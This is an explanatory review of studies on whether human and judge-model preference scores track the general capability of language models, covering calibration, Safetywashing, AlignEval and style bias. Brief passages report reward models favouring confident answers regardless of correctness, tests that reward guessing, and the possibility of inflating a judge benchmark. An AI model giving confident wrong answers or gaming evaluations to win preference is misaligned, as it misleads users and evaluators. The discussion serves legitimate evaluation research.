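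*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining should produce calibrated models. Suppose a model gives 70% to one of two possible answers, on a kind of question where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is −(0.6 log 0.7 + 0.4 log 0.3), or 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining should lead the model to make this easy improvement, provided the model can predict before it starts writing how likely it is to end up with each answer. Tuning towards human preferences rewards something else, so it doesn't create a similar incentive to keep the probabilities accurate.

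The theory's predictions held up in tests. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models from several families were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so when they reasoned step by step, presumably because a model cannot easily predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Chat models were not reliably calibrated with any style of answer.

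### Why preference tests do not show these losses

In a typical preference test, a rater sees one answer from each model. A model that writes ten nearly identical poems would win as many votes as one that writes ten different poems of the same quality, because no rater sees all ten. Raters don't see probabilities either, so a wrong date looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 55% or 99%.

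Raters don't always reward an advantage they can see. The base model's poems, for example, were original but less popular. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models gave higher scores to confident answers whether or not they were correct. Tests with an answer key can also encourage confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most of these tests give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

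A loss of variety in a model's answers matters when people repeat a factual question to check whether the answer is reliable. It doesn't affect someone who asks only once if the model would have given the same correct answer every time. Huang and colleagues measured how well disagreement among repeated answers identified the wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The base models scored 0.78 and the chat models 0.51.

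## How closely preference scores follow general capability across models

Most leaderboards compare chat models with each other rather than with their base models. Among chat models, those that people prefer also tend to do well on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Comparing a chat model with its base model can show a different pattern. For example, tuning LLaMA into Vicuna raised its MT-Bench score far more than its MMLU score.

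### Comparing within a pair and across pairs

The table shows two matched pairs with invented figures.

| Invented model | General capability | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| A, base | 50 | 20 |
| A, chat | 51 | 60 |
| B, base | 70 | 25 |
| B, chat | 71 | 80 |

In each pair, tuning raises the capability score by one point and the preference score by at least 40, so capability can't explain why people prefer the chat model to its base. But of the two chat models, the more capable one has the higher preference score. If many more pairs followed this pattern, ranking the chat models by capability would give the same order as ranking them by preference.

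Both results can hold because developers have tuned every chat model. Differences in rank between chat models must therefore come from something that varies among them, which could include capability and how well each model was tuned.

Researchers usually measure the relationship with a *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The rank correlation across all four invented models is 0.8, even though capability explains almost none of the gap in preference scores within either pair. A high correlation across a mixed group of models is therefore not evidence that tuning works by adding capability.

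### The capability score in *Safetywashing*

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether benchmarks that developers cite as evidence of safety mostly measure capability. They included preference tests because many developers treat matching human preferences as part of safety. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and MATH.
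2. They rescaled each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differed most. This sum is a model's capability score.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety or preference test.

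If zᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on test *j*, and wⱼ is that test's weight, then

capability score of model i = Σ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in chat models' results on the 12 tests, and 78.3% in base models' results. Ren and colleagues analysed the 26 chat models and 27 base models separately. Most models in the two groups came from the same families, such as Llama, Qwen1.5, Falcon and Mixtral. The table shows how closely each test followed the capability score. It includes MMLU and MATH for comparison, since both are part of that score.

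| Test | Correlation, chat models | Correlation, base models |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Arena | 0.62 | – |
| AlpacaEval | 0.60 | – |
| IFEval | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| MMLU | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| MATH | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Among chat models, MT-Bench scores correlated with general capability almost as strongly as MMLU scores did, and Arena scores about as strongly as MATH scores. Correlations with training compute were similar, at 0.80 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Arena. Ren and colleagues conclude that preference tests largely measure capability, and that many distinctions between the two are "distinctions without a difference".

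That conclusion fits MT-Bench better than Arena. A rank correlation of 0.62 accounts for only about 39% of the variation in Arena ranks. With 26 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.3 and 0.8. The Arena figure is based on fewer models because some were not on the site. Eight of the 26 were different sizes of Qwen1.5, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

The study does not compare chat models with their own base models. Llama 3 70B has a capability score of 4.47 as a base model and 4.58 as a chat model, but these scores can't be compared because each is relative to the model's own group. Ren and colleagues report that some of the best base models beat many of the chat models on MT-Bench. This is less surprising given that the chat models included one with only half a billion parameters.

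The IFEval row may be the most informative for matched pairs. Capability hardly predicted which base models followed instructions, but it predicted moderately well which chat models did. One explanation is that a model's capability shows in its replies only after it has learned to treat a prompt as a request. With fewer than 30 models in each group, the difference is only suggestive.

### One chat model in four sizes

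*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) studied the same question with paid raters. About 2,100 people compared answers from four Llama 2 chat models with GPT-3.5's on more than 13,000 single questions and longer conversations. The Llama 2 models had 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters and similar tuning. The researchers then compared the ratings with scores on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks.

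Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings. The exceptions were ratings for language help and open question answering, which were unrelated to most benchmarks, and ratings on safety and adversarial prompts, which tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor.

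The study covers only four models, and two unrelated rankings of four models match exactly one time in 24. Any two scores that rise steadily with size will also look closely related. The study supports the view that people prefer more capable models when the tuning stays much the same, but it can't show how much a change in tuning would matter.

### Reweighting existing questions to predict preferences

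If preference scores mostly reflected general capability, a plain average of capability tests should predict them. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested this with 4,364 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They then looked for a better prediction by giving each of about 21,000 questions its own weight:

score of model i = Σ wₘ xᵢₘ

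Here xᵢₘ is 1 if model *i* answered question *m* correctly and 0 if not. A program adjusts the weights until the scores put as many pairs of models as possible in the preferred order. A weight can be negative, so a correct answer can lower a model's score.

The preferences came from reward models, not people. The reward models rated each model's replies to IFEval prompts, and the resulting ranking served as the target. The study's figures therefore measure agreement with reward models, not with Arena. The table shows rank correlations with one reward model's helpfulness ranking, only for models that the program did not use to learn the weights.

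| Models tested | Plain average | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2% of all models | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Over 13 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Over 30 billion parameters | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Over 70 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

Across models of all sizes, the plain average predicted the ranking about as well as the capability score in *Safetywashing* predicted Arena's ranking. Among the largest models alone, the average had almost no predictive value. Capability may therefore explain why a large model beats a small one but not which of two large models people would choose. The leaderboard also included base models. This could weaken the correlation because a base model and its chat version can have similar test scores but give very different replies.

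The success of reweighting shows that a model's pattern of right and wrong answers helps predict how highly a reward model will score its replies, but it does not show which skills are responsible. In a separate experiment, Gutierrez and colleagues used a ranking on physics questions as the target. A request for a rap that avoided certain words received one of the largest weights, while several geometry problems received almost none. The weights may partly reflect which family a model belongs to or how it was tuned.

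How well the method works also depends on the target. With a different reward model for helpfulness, the correlation for the largest models reached only 0.33. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) proposes a similar way of weighting benchmark items but fits the weights to people's satisfaction ratings, a more direct measure of what users like.

### Ranking models by how well they judge

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, tried to predict preferences without grading a model's own answers. In their benchmark, AlignEval, the model is given an instruction and two existing answers and picks the better one. The model's score is its agreement with verdicts collected in advance from a stronger model, corrected for chance.

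Researchers ranked 15 tuned models in two ways. For the first ranking, GPT-4o compared each model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of a baseline model. For the second, the 15 models judged the same comparisons, and the researchers ranked them by how well they agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, which fell to 0.79 when the researchers kept only the roughly half of comparisons in which GPT-4o changed its verdict after the answers swapped places.

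AlignEval has 2,671 comparisons. Across 23 tuned models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with Arena's style-controlled ranking when GPT-4o supplied the verdicts and 0.89 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Arena-Hard, which needs a judge model for every new answer, reached 0.91. IFEval reached 0.92, and averaging a model's ranks on AlignEval and IFEval gave 0.95.

These results do not settle what preference scores measure. Choosing the better of two technical answers often requires knowing which one is correct, so AlignEval may predict Arena ranks because both depend on capability. Liu and colleagues warn that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval score by training it as a judge, without improving its answers.

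MixEval, which uses questions with known answers that resemble real users' queries, had a correlation of 0.82 with Arena. This was lower than IFEval's, though with 23 models the difference could be chance. Gemma 2 2B ranked above Tülu 2 DPO 70B on Arena (110th versus 119th) but scored lower on MixEval (26.2 versus 44.7). Arena had already adjusted for length and formatting, so those features are unlikely to fully explain the reversal.

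### When a judge prefers style to substance

A preference score can also differ from capability because the judge rewards other qualities. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judge models to rate Arena-Hard answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across four judges, the overall rating had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.73 with safety. But each judge gave all the ratings together, so its overall impression may have influenced its style rating.

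The researchers also altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the answers as concise as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and the factual error affects only part of it. Still, a false answer would usually leave a user worse off than a sarcastic one.

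Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks with known answers into SOS-Bench to measure substance separately. SOS-Bench covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The next table compares versions of Llama 3 8B that differ only in tuning. Each pair of rows shows a model after SFT and then after DPO.

| Tuning | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
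|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu data | 4.3 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| Tülu data, then DPO | 12.4 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| UltraChat data | 9.2 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| UltraChat data, then DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 |
| Magpie data | 18.0 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |
| Magpie data, then DPO | 40.8 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard score and lowered world knowledge every time. Before DPO, the model tuned on Tülu data led on all three measures of substance but came last on Arena-Hard. Differences in pretraining can't explain this. Human voters may care more about errors than these judges did, but Arena's factuality ranking suggests that votes and accuracy are only weakly related too.

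### Two ways to read the correlation

One interpretation is that preference scores measure general capability through conversation. People prefer correct, well-reasoned answers, and a more capable model gives more of them. If so, two equally capable chat models should get about the same preference score, and any remaining difference should come from noise or a bias towards style.

Preference scores may instead measure a property separate from general capability, such as skill at working out what a person wants and answering in a useful form. This skill depends partly on capability, because a model can't explain what it hasn't learned, but tuning determines how well the model uses what it has learned. If so, equally capable models should differ in their preference scores, and those differences should recur with new prompts and raters.

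Feuer and colleagues' figures for eight leading models allow a rough test. Arena had a correlation of 0.81 with Arena-Hard and 0.68 with HELM, a suite of tests with known answers. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.40 with HELM. If the capability that HELM measures were all that the two preference tests had in common, their correlation would be about 0.68 × 0.40, or 0.27. Removing the part that HELM predicts leaves a *partial correlation* of

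(0.81 − 0.68 × 0.40) / √((1 − 0.68²) × (1 − 0.40²)) = 0.80

The preference tests therefore seem to share something that HELM does not measure. It could be conversational skill, a bias toward the same style, or some other capability. With only eight models, the true figure could be as low as 0.1.

Individual voters may not share a single scale. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study by Garbacea and colleagues that estimated a separate ranking for each of 115 arena voters. Their average correlation with the overall ranking was only 0.04. Much of this disagreement may be noise, since each person cast few votes, and another way of calculating the rankings gave 0.43. But if tastes vary this much, adding up many votes would cancel out many of the differences and leave what most voters agree on, such as a dislike of obvious mistakes. An overall ranking could then follow capability more closely than any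 one person's preferences.

The strongest evidence that preference scores reflect more than capability comes from experiments that tune one base model in several ways. Feuer and colleagues' versions of Llama 3 8B scored between 4.3 and 40.8 on Arena-Hard, while their world knowledge scores stayed between 21.4 and 25.5. Singh and colleagues' experiment with Arena training data had a similar result. Both experiments used judge models, so the tuning may mainly have taught the models a style that judges like.

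A better test would tune several base models of different capability with each of several methods, then have people compare the answers and check the facts. If the base models ranked in the same order under every method, and the choice of method made little difference, preference would appear to reflect capability as it shows in conversation. If people preferred the answers from some methods on every base model, even after checking the facts, that would suggest preference also reflects a property separate from capability. If those methods helped the more capable base models more, that would suggest capability supports this property.
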